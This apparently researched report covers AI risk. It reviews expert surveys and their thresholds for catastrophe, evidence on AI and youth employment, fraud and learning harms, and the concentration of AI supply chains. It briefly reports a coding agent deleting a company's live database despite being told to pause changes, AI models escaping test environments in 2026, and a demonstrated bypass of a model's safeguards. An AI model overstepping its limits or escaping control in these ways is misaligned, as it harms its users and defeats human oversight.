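Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, divided AI risk into 24 categories and surveyed 272 specialists from 37 countries about them. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to sway the group, and sharing reasons exposes disagreements that arise only because people understood a term differently. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed them all.

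The experts rated only the risks they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), to show how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce them. With business as usual, the experts' average estimates gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. These five had the highest mean severity:

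| Risk | Mean severity, 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Chance with mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" includes AI that can deceive people, design weapons or copy itself, whether the harm comes from deliberate misuse or is unintended. "Competitive dynamics" means companies or states race to build AI and release unsafe systems as a result. The severity scores of the five risks differ by at most 0.05, so their order means very little.

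Mean severity is also a questionable way to rank risks. The financial loss at each level is roughly a hundred times that of the level below, but averaging the level numbers treats every step as equal. For example, a risk certain to cause severe harm scores 4.0 and costs at most $10 billion, while a risk with a 50% chance of minor harm and a 50% chance of catastrophic harm scores only 3.5 but has an expected cost of at least $50 billion.

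How nearer harms rank against AGI-centred scenarios depends on the measure used. The experts gave misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals that people did not intend, about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe, well above the figure for false information. But false information is among the top five risks by mean severity, and misalignment isn't.

With mitigation, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), power centralisation (11%), and "inequality and unemployment" (11%). Misalignment fell to 9%, below two harms that need no AGI. Perhaps the experts thought misalignment was easier to reduce, but Saeri and colleagues point out that higher estimates also had further to fall. They described the mitigation scenario only briefly, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies. A gap of two or three points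 is also small, given that the business-as-usual estimates in the table have a margin of error of about five points or more either way.

Saeri and colleagues then asked everyone to name the three risks that concerned them most, including risks outside their own field. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by power centralisation and then large-scale disinformation and influence, at 22.1%. Loss of consensus reality, where people no longer share a common set of facts, tied with dangerous capabilities at 21.6%. Overreliance on AI came 8th, although it ranked 20th for severity.

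The way the researchers divided the risks probably affected this result. They separated disinformation, false information and loss of consensus reality. If they had merged just disinformation and loss of consensus reality, between 22% and 44% of people would have chosen the combined category, depending on how many chose both, and it might have come first. Other categories overlap too. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks".

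### What counts as a catastrophe?

MIT's summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, opens with the finding about 18 of 24 risks. In this study, a harm was catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

The thresholds are far from equal. If $100 billion were as bad as a million deaths, each life would be worth $100,000, but governments in rich countries typically use figures in the millions when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. A $100 billion loss is also less than a thousandth of annual world output, which exceeds $100 trillion, so it would hardly qualify for the World Economic Forum's list of risks that would hurt a "significant proportion" of global GDP, population or natural resources.

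Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it to $100 billion after a pilot test because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage every year. A harm that costs $20 billion a year would still reach the new threshold in five years if an expert added up the losses. The Forum cites an estimate that pollution linked to AI infrastructure could cost public health in the United States over $20 billion a year by 2028. Experts who gave environmental harm a 12% chance of catastrophe may therefore have been thinking of accumulated losses rather than a sudden disaster.

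The threshold therefore puts a slow build-up of losses in the same category as a pandemic, permanent dictatorship and human extinction. Estimates are much lower under a stricter definition. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with those of forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at around 800 million deaths, where estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. Different people made those forecasts, so the threshold may not explain the whole gap, but it must explain much of it.

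Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That is convincing if the catastrophe is a million deaths, but less so if it is a loss of $100 billion, since an ordinary recession in a large economy can cost more. The study doesn't separate the two, so an official can't tell how much of each estimate concerns deaths.

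Combining the estimates would also be a mistake. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% (1 − 0.9<sup>18</sup>). Saeri and colleagues warn against this kind of inference. They did not ask for a combined probability, and catastrophes are likely to be correlated, since one event could fall under several headings.

### What AI researchers say

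Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the latest survey. The researchers answered in December 2024, but the results came out in September 2026, according to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania. The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or permanently and severely disempower humanity. The mean of 1,489 answers was 18% and the median was 10%.

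In the 2023 edition, a question on the same outcomes had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so the median doubled while the mean hardly moved. People often answer such questions in round numbers, so a fairly small change in opinion can move the median straight from 5% to 10%. The wording matters too. As AI Impacts explains in its *FAQ*, the organisers used four versions of the question, some with a time limit, and in 2023 one of them already had a median of 10%.

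Researchers disagree widely about the chance that AI will cause extinction or disempowerment. In the December 2024 answers, a quarter of them put it at 1% or less and a quarter at 25% or more. About three quarters put it at 1% or more, so most of them do not consider it negligible. The commentator Richard Hanania concludes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the field can't agree on anything, which leaves outsiders with no consensus to follow, but this is fair only about the size of the risk.

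Many researchers are also concerned about harms short of extinction. In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers about eleven bad scenarios over the next 30 years. TIME's article *Katja Grace* gives two examples: authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, and AI making economic inequality worse. AI Impacts reports that, for each scenario, at least a third of participants thought substantial or extreme concern was justified. More than half thought so for six of the scenarios, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

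Experts are often both hopeful and worried about AI. In a survey by AI Impacts, 68% of respondents thought human-level AI was more likely to have good outcomes than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more.

AI Impacts asked researchers for a probability of extinction but a level of concern about the other scenarios, so these answers don't show whether they would rank inequality above extinction. A researcher could consistently give extinction a 5% chance, call inequality an extreme concern, and still want governments to deal with extinction first because it would be so much worse.

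### Averages and respondents

A few very high answers can raise the mean to 18% while the median stays at 10%. For example, if five researchers answered 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%, their median would be 10% and their mean about 18%. The median is the middle researcher's answer. The mean gives every answer equal weight, which makes sense if each researcher is equally likely to be right, but a handful of extreme answers can change it a lot.

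The figures in the MIT study are means, and a mean of 10% could come from ten experts who all said 10%, or from nine who said 5% and one who said 55%. Saeri and colleagues report that experts differed sharply on the probability of catastrophe, so the statement that "experts" see a 10% chance may be true of few of them.

People who join a survey may also differ from those who do not. About a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts contacted for its latest survey replied. Saeri and colleagues could track 826 of the experts they invited, and 163 of those (20%) completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form. Each expert rated risks in their own specialism, and someone who has spent years studying biological weapons is probably more worried about them than most people are. Saeri and colleagues accept that their panel may be more concerned than experts in general. They also note that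 specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions.

An audience at Harvard University is an extreme example of self-selection. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to an event on the subject answered a version of the AI Impacts question before it began, and their mean estimate was 50.5%, three times that of AI researchers in 2023. The organisers had changed the wording and asked more than two years later, so self-selection probably explains only part of the difference.

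Selection can distort a survey of AI researchers in another way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Such researchers might expect powerful AI, and so both its benefits and its dangers, to arrive sooner.

Each group is better placed to answer some questions than others. The Forum's respondents can compare the risks of AI with those of war or floods, though many of them know little about how AI works. The specialists in the MIT study compared AI risks only with one another. Researchers who build AI understand the technology but aren't necessarily experts on unemployment or dictatorship.

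All three groups answered before AI models escaped from test environments in the summer of 2026, and they might answer differently now. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This doesn't show which risk they rank highest, because people can support a slowdown out of fear for jobs, elections or human survival.

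### How the assessment period changes a ranking

Saeri and colleagues chose a five-year period because it is short enough for experts to draw on observable trends but long enough for AI to advance suddenly. This is sensible for fraud or cyberattacks, but an estimate of AGI risk over five years depends on both how dangerous experts think AGI would be and when they think it will arrive.

Suppose an expert thinks AGI would bring a 25% chance of catastrophe soon after it arrives. She gives it a 20% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 90% chance by 2060. She would then put the risk of catastrophe from AGI at 5% by 2030 (0.20 × 0.25) and 22.5% by 2060 (0.90 × 0.25). A colleague who agrees about the danger but gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 would put the risk by that year at 15%. In a survey covering only the period to 2030, he would appear three times as worried as she does.

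Many researchers expect AGI later than that, at least on a demanding definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the median estimate in the 2023 AI Impacts survey was a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047. An expert with that view could consider AGI the greatest danger humanity faces and still give it a low score in the MIT study. The Forum's ten-year period, which ends in 2036, would also leave out most of the risk.

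A short period also excludes some harms that don't depend on AGI. If AI gradually takes over the tasks that train junior lawyers and programmers, a shortage of experienced lawyers and programmers might appear only after ten or fifteen years. Saeri and colleagues add that when experts decide whether a harm would reach a threshold, they may find it easier to picture a security disaster than a slow social change.

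Some of the AI Impacts questions set no time limit, so they exclude none of these harms. But the answers then depend on technology and institutions that nobody can observe yet, and no forecast can be shown to be too high, because the period never ends. Organisers could keep a short period for harms with a track record and ask separately when AGI is likely to arrive and how likely a catastrophe would be within, say, ten years of its arrival. The answers would show whether experts disagree about how dangerous AGI is or only about when it will arrive.

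## How large are the social and economic harms so far?

The surveys in section 3 asked experts mainly about the future. Assessors can use payroll records, crime reports and classroom experiments to measure harms that have already happened. These sources give firmer numbers, though it is often unclear how much of a measured change AI caused. Much of the research is about jobs.

### How AI can disrupt work

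AI usually takes over some of a job's tasks rather than all of them. A junior lawyer might search for precedents, summarise documents, draft letters and sit in on client meetings. If software does the first two well, the firm needs fewer hours of junior work per case. Economists call an occupation "exposed" to AI if AI could do or speed up many of its tasks. Exposed workers may gain or lose, because employers can use AI to replace their work or to help them do more of it.

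Firms often find it easier to leave posts unfilled than to dismiss people, so people looking for their first job may suffer first. Junior workers may also be easier to replace. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, suggest that AI substitutes best for codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures. AI may complement the tacit knowledge that experienced workers gain through practice. Most of what new graduates know is codified.

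When more people apply for each opening, junior workers have less bargaining power, and employers and AI suppliers can keep more of the gains (section 5 covers the concentration of wealth and power). Pay may still rise if AI takes over the simple tasks in a job, because the remaining work requires more skill and fewer people do it. If AI takes over the expert tasks, more people can do the job and pay may drop.

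Cheaper work can also create jobs if lower prices lead customers to buy much more of it. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) calls this the Jevons paradox. Suppose AI halves the hours needed to design a website. Total hours fall by 20% if customers respond to lower prices by ordering 60% more websites (0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8), but rise by 25% if they order 150% more (0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25). AI may also create new tasks, such as checking its output. Theory alone can't predict whether these gains will outweigh the jobs lost.

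### Young workers in the United States

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and looked at how employment had changed since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

| Workers at the ADP firms | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
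|---|---|
| All workers | +6% |
| All ages, most exposed group of occupations | +4% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed groups | −11% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed groups | +10% |
| Ages 35–49, two most exposed groups | +10% |

Employment of young workers in exposed occupations was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with that of their peers. On an index starting at 100, it fell to 89 instead of rising to 110. With data to July 2025, the same calculation gave 15%. The 13% headline figure in the study's first version isn't comparable with the 19%, because it came from a statistical model that adjusted for shocks to each firm.

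The 19% gap opened because firms hired fewer young workers into exposed occupations. Those already in these jobs became less likely to leave, whether by choice or not. Some who would once have become programmers presumably found less exposed work, which widened the gap by lowering employment in exposed jobs and raising it in less exposed ones. The gap doesn't mean that a fifth of young workers lost their jobs, since total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at these firms fell by only about 2%, although it grew in every older age group. Base pay for young workers in exposed occupations hardly changed compared with that of other workers, but the records omit bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

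Some of the best evidence that AI contributed to the gap comes from data on how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Employment of young workers fell most in occupations where people tended to use Claude to complete whole tasks, and there was no similar pattern where they tended to use it for help with their own work. A general slump in hiring would not obviously produce this difference.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap between the most and least exposed groups, and some of their own checks weaken the case that it did. The gap halves, from about 18 percentage points to 9, when they adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation. Something else may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, or AI may be replacing what universities teach, in which case the adjustment hides part of its effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues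 treat the two figures as the ends of a range.

The gap is also much smaller in the American Community Survey, a large national government survey. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers grew 2.2 points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed, and the margin of error included zero. In the ADP payroll records, the difference over that period was 13.2 points. The ADP sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, so the 19% may considerably overstate the national gap.

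### Remote work as a rival explanation

In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says that junior hiring started to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release. He suspects that remote work, rather than AI, caused the decline. Even in September 2023, only 3.7% of firms reported using AI, according to a US Census Bureau survey cited by Employ America.

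Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that the trends began to diverge before ChatGPT. In their data, employment of young people in the most exposed occupations boomed early in the pandemic relative to the least exposed, then fell back to its earlier relative position by November 2022. The decline continued for more than three years after that, to about 17 points below the pre-pandemic position, so it was more than a return to normal. But remote work also outlasted the pandemic and may have contributed to the decline.

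*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) tests AI and remote work against each other as explanations for reduced junior hiring. It uses records of 243 million new hires, assembled from CVs, and 407 million online job advertisements from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Remote work could reduce junior hiring because managers find it harder to supervise and teach people they rarely see. Remote work and AI also affect largely the same occupations. The correlation between exposure to one and exposure to the other is 0.77, where 1 would mean that the two rankings of occupations were identical.

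Lambert and Schindler first analysed exposure to AI and exposure to remote work separately. In both cases, juniors' share of new hires fell about five percentage points more by 2025 in highly exposed occupations, such as financial analysis, than in occupations with little exposure, such as carpentry. When they analysed the two together, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often statistically indistinguishable from zero.

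Most occupations score high on both AI exposure and suitability for remote work, or low on both, so this kind of test depends on the exceptions. Receptionists are exposed to AI but can't easily work from home, while lawyers can work from home but are less exposed to AI. According to *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, junior hiring fell further in jobs like law than in jobs like reception, which supports the remote-work explanation.

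Others have reached similar conclusions. *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (2026), an analysis from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, estimates that remote work can explain 64% of the recent rise in unemployment among young college graduates. Temple University (2026) reports that the economist Joshua Mask found lower earnings among new workers in occupations exposed to remote work, but no consistent negative effects in occupations exposed to AI.

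However, when Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's method to the payroll records as closely as they could, exposure to AI still predicted a fall in young workers' share of new hires. They also found that young workers did worse in more exposed occupations even among jobs that people can't do from home. The two teams used different records and defined "junior" differently, one by the role's seniority and the other by the worker's age, so neither has necessarily made a mistake.

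AI and remote work may also reinforce each other. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that firms that took up remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI. If so, the two together may have caused part of the decline. Lambert and Schindler say their results don't rule out large effects of AI on the labour market, because they studied only the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025.

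A weak job market could also explain part of the problem. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over three years among young Americans with and without degrees, and concludes that AI is probably not driving the weakness. The rise in both groups is good evidence of a broader problem, but AI could still be making it worse for graduates.

### South Korea

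The Bank of Korea studied similar questions with national pension records and a labour survey. According to Asia Business Daily's *AI Accelerates Youth Unemployment* (2026), Koreans aged 15 to 29 held 285,000 fewer jobs in June 2026 than in mid-2022, and 268,000 of these losses (94%) were in industries highly exposed to AI. People in their fifties gained 173,000 jobs in the same industries. Youth employment in information technology services fell by 31.4%, according to the news agency IANS (2026).

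The 94% is less striking if most young Koreans with jobs already worked in highly exposed industries. The number of young people with jobs also falls when there are fewer young people, and South Korea has had low birth rates for decades. Neither point easily explains why young people with four-year degrees now have a higher unemployment rate (7.0%) than those with less education (5.4%), when the two rates used to be about the same.

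In both South Korea and the United States, employment of young people fell more where AI automates work than where it assists workers. But in South Korea, more young people also lost jobs they already had. In industries highly exposed to AI, about 32% more did so in the past four years than in 2016–2019.

The Bank of Korea's study can't separate AI's effect from other causes, as the World Internet Conference report notes. Among those causes, Oh Samil, who heads the bank's employment research team, mentions a return to normal after excessive hiring, the spread of remote work, and employers' long-standing preference for experienced recruits. He thinks hiring was already changing and AI accelerated the change.

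### No sign of mass displacement

Young workers are losing opportunities in these records, but there is no sign of economy-wide job losses from AI. Employment at the ADP firms was still growing in June 2026, even in the most exposed occupations. The Bank of Korea found little change in most main employment indicators. Lambert and Schindler cite a study by Humlum and Vestergaard, who linked Danish surveys of AI use to official labour records and estimated little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release.

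However, even a steep fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 barely changes the overall figure, because they make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample. Inequality, which respondents to the World Economic Forum survey ranked 7th over both two and ten years, could therefore grow well before total employment falls. Evidence on pay is mixed. Base pay changed little in the ADP records, but Lambert and Schindler cite a study by Azar and colleagues in which starting wages for junior positions fell by 6.3% at exposed firms.

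AI is now much more common at work than the Census figure for 2023 suggests, though estimates vary widely because surveys measure different things. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research in which nearly 50% of American workers had adopted AI. The World Internet Conference report includes official European figures showing that over 40% of information and communication firms used AI in 2025. It also includes a 2026 McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function.

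The McKinsey survey counts a firm as a user even if only one department uses AI, while a survey of firms can miss staff who use a chatbot without telling their employer. None of these figures measures how much work AI has taken over, so high adoption is compatible with stable employment. AI could also affect jobs while adoption is low, for example if firms stop hiring juniors because they expect AI to do their work soon.

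### Harms outside the labour market

AI's role is easier to identify in a fraud that uses a cloned voice than in a fall in hiring. The World Internet Conference report cites FBI warnings that attackers have been using AI-generated voices since April 2025 to impersonate senior American officials. They try to win the victim's trust and then gain access to accounts, sensitive information or money. Other criminals have used synthetic speech to pose as technical support staff and persuade people to pay fees or install malicious software.

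These cases show that the harm is real but not how large it is. Impersonation fraud is older than AI, so an assessor would need to know how much more money victims lose because of AI, but many victims can't tell whether a voice was synthetic.

Non-consensual sexual images are even harder to count. An image can humiliate its subject even if nobody asks for money. Any count based on reports will probably be too low, because victims often have reasons to stay silent, and a fake picture that pupils pass around a school may never reach the police or a journalist.

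AI agents also cause losses by accident. In July 2025, an agent on an online coding platform deleted a company's live database even though the user had asked it to pause changes to the code.

Evidence that AI can harm learning comes from a randomised experiment, which can establish cause much more convincingly than a comparison of occupations. Bastani and colleagues studied nearly 1,000 high school students practising mathematics, some of whom had an AI tutor that could give them the answers. These students did better in practice, but when the researchers took the tutor away, the same students scored about 17% lower in exams than those who had never used AI. They had apparently relied on the tutor instead of learning the method.

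The experiment covered one subject and can't show how long the loss lasts. The title of the paper, which the World Internet Conference report cites, attributes the harm to generative AI "without guardrails", so the result shouldn't be applied to every AI tutor. A tutor that gives hints instead of answers might do less harm or even help.

### Why incident counts are not rates

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the database of media reports mentioned in section 2. The totals given there work out to about 225 records a month in 2024, 383 in 2025 and at least 575 from January to August 2026.

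The number of records more than doubled, but AI use also grew quickly over these years, so the rate of harm per use could have fallen. The records also aren't a reliable count of harms. Software gathers news stories, classifies them and groups those about the same event, so the total depends partly on what journalists cover and how the software sorts the stories.

The OECD, for example, has two entries for one gradual trend in South Korean youth employment, and each counts as much as a single deepfake. *AI Automation Drives Sharp Decline in Youth Employment in South Korea* (2026) records coverage of the August study as an "AI Incident", and *AI Adoption Leads to Significant Youth Job Losses in South Korea* (2025) covers earlier findings from the same bank.

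According to the AI-generated summary in the 2026 entry, AI "has led to a significant reduction in youth employment", though the bank's researchers had warned against blaming AI alone. The summary also gives the number of lost jobs as the malformed figure "28,5000". The OECD tells readers not to report this information as its official view. The database is still useful for finding cases and noticing new kinds of harm, but it can't show whether AI is becoming more dangerous to use.

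### Should governments wait for clearer data on jobs?

The case for acting early is that delay could do lasting damage, because people acquire many of their skills in their first jobs. Lambert and Schindler warn that a persistent fall in junior hiring would reduce the future supply of experienced workers and do long-term harm to the careers of people who started work during it. If economists don't agree on the cause until 2030, someone who failed to find a first job in 2024 will be close to thirty by then.

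The data also lag behind the technology, as in the evidence dilemma from section 1. Lambert and Schindler's records end in 2025, and the American Community Survey comparison ends in 2024. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* notes that its Claude usage data predate a marked improvement in autonomous coding in early 2026.

However, acting on the wrong diagnosis could waste money. Lambert and Schindler think that better management could overcome the problems remote work creates for junior workers, and that more dramatic policies would be needed only if AI were the main cause. The decline may also stop without intervention. Oh points out that young people use AI most and adapt to it best, so they could eventually gain from it, and he doubts that firms will keep undermining their own supply of talent for short-term savings.

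Some policies make sense whichever diagnosis is right. Oh proposes that governments subsidise training and mentoring within firms rather than subsidise hiring. This could help a junior whose routine tasks AI now does, or one whose manager works from home. Income support on the scale mass unemployment would require is harder to justify while total employment is growing, but a government could design it now and decide in advance what change in the figures would trigger it.

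## What are the dangers of depending on a few suppliers and developers?

Most of the harms in section 4 affect people separately, such as when a graduate doesn't get an interview or a victim sends money to a scammer who uses a cloned voice. When many organisations rely on the same AI supplier, a single failure can hurt all of them at once. The supplier also gains power over them, because it can raise its prices or refuse to serve a customer. Fragile supply and concentrated power often have the same cause, but either can occur without the other. A monopolist has power over its customers even if its service never breaks down. A small firm that makes one essential component may have little power, but a fire at its factory could still halt an industry.

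### From the chip factory to the chatbot

Suppose a customer asks her bank's chatbot about a mortgage. The bank probably pays a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic for access to the model behind the chatbot, rather than training its own. The developer runs the model in a data centre, which often belongs to a cloud company that rents out computing power. The data centre needs a great deal of electricity and thousands of specialised chips. Nvidia designs most of these chips, and TSMC makes them for Nvidia in Taiwan. TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands sells.

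| Stage | Main suppliers | What a failure would do |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | Delay new chip factories |
| Chip manufacture | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel well behind | Stop most deliveries of new AI chips |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Limit how many AI processors anyone can finish |
| Electricity | Local grids and power stations | Shut down or delay particular data centres |
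| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba | Cut off many models and services within minutes |
| Base models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few others | Cut off every service built on the model, or introduce errors into it |

The bank's customer would notice some of these failures much sooner than others. If ASML stopped deliveries, existing chips and the chatbot would keep working. But the failures that customers notice later would also take longer to repair, because a new chip factory takes years to build.

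Shortages can also occur without any breakdown. AI processors need a fast, stacked type of memory, and three firms make almost all of it. As demand from data centres grew in 2025, these firms shifted production from ordinary memory towards the stacked type. Ordinary memory prices then rose for makers of phones and computers, including those whose products had little to do with AI.

In *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, divides the generative AI supply chain into five layers: hardware, computing infrastructure, training data, pre-trained models and applications. It describes specialised chips as the most concentrated layer. Cloud computing is also concentrated, because newcomers would have to match years of investment and customers find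 it expensive to leave. Data can also entrench a company's position, since a popular service collects more data, which improves the service and attracts more users.

The same companies increasingly operate at several layers. A cloud company may design chips, secure its own energy supply and offer models that run best on its own machines. Customers often get a faster and cheaper service this way, but they have to replace more if they leave.

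### Ten banks and one model

A supplier that many organisations share can be a single point of failure. It also makes the organisations' failures correlated, meaning that they tend to happen together.

Suppose ten banks use AI to check payments for fraud, and any provider's model is unavailable on 1% of days, or three to four days a year. If each bank has its own provider and outages are independent, at least one bank has trouble on almost 10% of days (1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>), but the chance that all ten fail on the same day is practically zero (0.01<sup>10</sup>). If all ten share one provider, there is trouble on only 1% of days, but it always affects every bank. Each bank loses the same number of days on average in both cases, but when only one bank fails, a customer whose payment doesn't go through can use an account at another bank.

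Using several model providers helps only if they don't depend on the same supplier. Suppose the ten banks divide their business among three providers. If each provider fails independently on 1% of days, the chance that all three fail on the same day is one in a million (0.01<sup>3</sup>). If all three rent computing from one cloud company that fails on 0.5% of days, the chance is at least one in 200. A bank may not know that its providers share a cloud company, because it has no contract with that company. The Financial Stability Board considers these indirect suppliers among the hardest parts of the supply chain to assess.

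A backup provider may also help less than a bank expects. One bank can switch easily on an ordinary day, but if ten switch in the same hour, the backup provider may not have enough chips to serve them.

Unlike an outage, a shared mistake can go unnoticed because every system appears to work normally. If ten banks use the same model to assess loans, and it underestimates the risk of lending to shopping centres, all ten will lend too much and take losses together. A supervisor who examined one bank at a time might find nothing unusual, because each bank's judgements would match the others'. When the Financial Stability Board surveyed authorities in early 2025, few collected any data on whether AI was leading financial firms to act alike.

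### What financial regulators know

Under the Financial Stability Board's framework, authorities should ask whether banks need a service for critical operations, how few companies supply it, and how easily a bank could replace it. No single factor makes a service dangerous to the whole financial system. For example, a tool that drafts staff newsletters does not threaten financial stability, even if only one company supplies it.

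The best public figures come from British surveys. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), third parties implemented a third of the AI uses that firms reported, up from 17% in 2022. The top three companies in each category accounted for 73% of the cloud providers that firms named, 44% of the model providers and 33% of the data providers. The figure for models was 18% in 2022, so concentration was growing quickly.

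The survey asked each firm to name its main providers, so these percentages don't measure market share. A provider may count equally whether a bank uses it for one experiment or for half its operations. When asked how much they depended on these services, firms rated only about 16% of third-party uses as highly material, and 12% of uses built on foundation models, the large pre-trained models that developers adapt to many tasks. The failure of a model provider in 2024 would therefore have been only a nuisance for most firms. But these ratings are self-reported and two years old, and the same firms ranked dependence on critical third parties as the second most important risk from AI to the financial system, behind cybersecurity.

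The Financial Stability Board reached a similar judgement in October 2025. Banks appeared to be adopting generative AI cautiously, with limited use in critical operations, but were exploring new uses. Many authorities asked firms which AI services they bought, but few asked which ones were critical. The Board found little evidence that any authority examined in depth how easily firms could replace them, which is the question that would matter most if a provider failed.

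British MPs have criticised this caution. Maddock-Jones reports in *FCA, Treasury and BoE failing to manage AI risks to financial markets* that the Treasury Committee found the authorities' current positions on AI exposed the public and the financial system to "potentially serious harm". In its *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, the Bank of England points to work with industry on concentration among model providers and promises a new survey in 2026.

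Other parts of the economy are probably no better prepared. The World Internet Conference assessed supply-chain security together with the governance of data and open-source software, and stable arrangements for these were in the same under-30% group as the incident reporting in section 2.

### When a government withdraws a model

A supplier may also cut customers off because a government orders it to. For several years, the United States has used export controls to limit sales of advanced chips, above all to China. On 12 June 2026, it extended them to AI models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the order, which required the company to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every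 customer. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It said the demonstration it reviewed had uncovered only a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. This is Anthropic's account, and the government did not publish its own. Zafar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls by 1 July without ever explaining them. Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* that Anthropic worked with regulators on a new filter to block misuse attempts and restored access gradually.

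The disruption was probably modest. Fable 5 had been available for only a few days, and Anthropic's other models kept working, so most customers could go back to an older one. But they first had to know where they were using it. The National Law Review advised companies to check their software for hidden references to the two models. Some systems adopt the latest model automatically, so a company could have come to depend on Fable 5 without anyone there choosing it.

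The episode exposed a risk to customers outside the United States that buying from several developers would not remove. A bank in Frankfurt might divide its work among three American companies on three clouds and still lose access to all of them if the US government issued the same order to all three. The Indian Express' *You might not be able to use Anthropic’s Fable 5. Here’s why* reports that Amazon's cloud service withdrew the two models in all regions at Anthropic's request.

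The American government depends on its suppliers too, and has tried to discipline them. The Indian Express also reports that, earlier in 2026, the government put Anthropic on a supply-chain blacklist after the company reportedly refused to let its AI be used for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

### Who has the strongest AI?

Few organisations can afford to compete at the frontier. xAI's Colossus supercomputer cost three to four billion dollars in processors alone, according to Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*. The Oxford economist also cites figures from Stanford University on how unevenly countries share the industry:

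| Country | Private investment in AI, 2013–2023 |
|---|---|
| United States | $335 billion |
| China | $104 billion |
| United Kingdom | $22 billion |
| Israel | $13 billion |
| Canada | $11 billion |

The United States accounts for 69% of the total for these five countries. It also produced 61 notable machine-learning models in 2023, compared with China's 15. These figures predate the largest spending on data centres, and a count of models is a poor guide to which are the most capable. Still, the money is heavily concentrated in two countries, and only a few companies in each can train frontier models.

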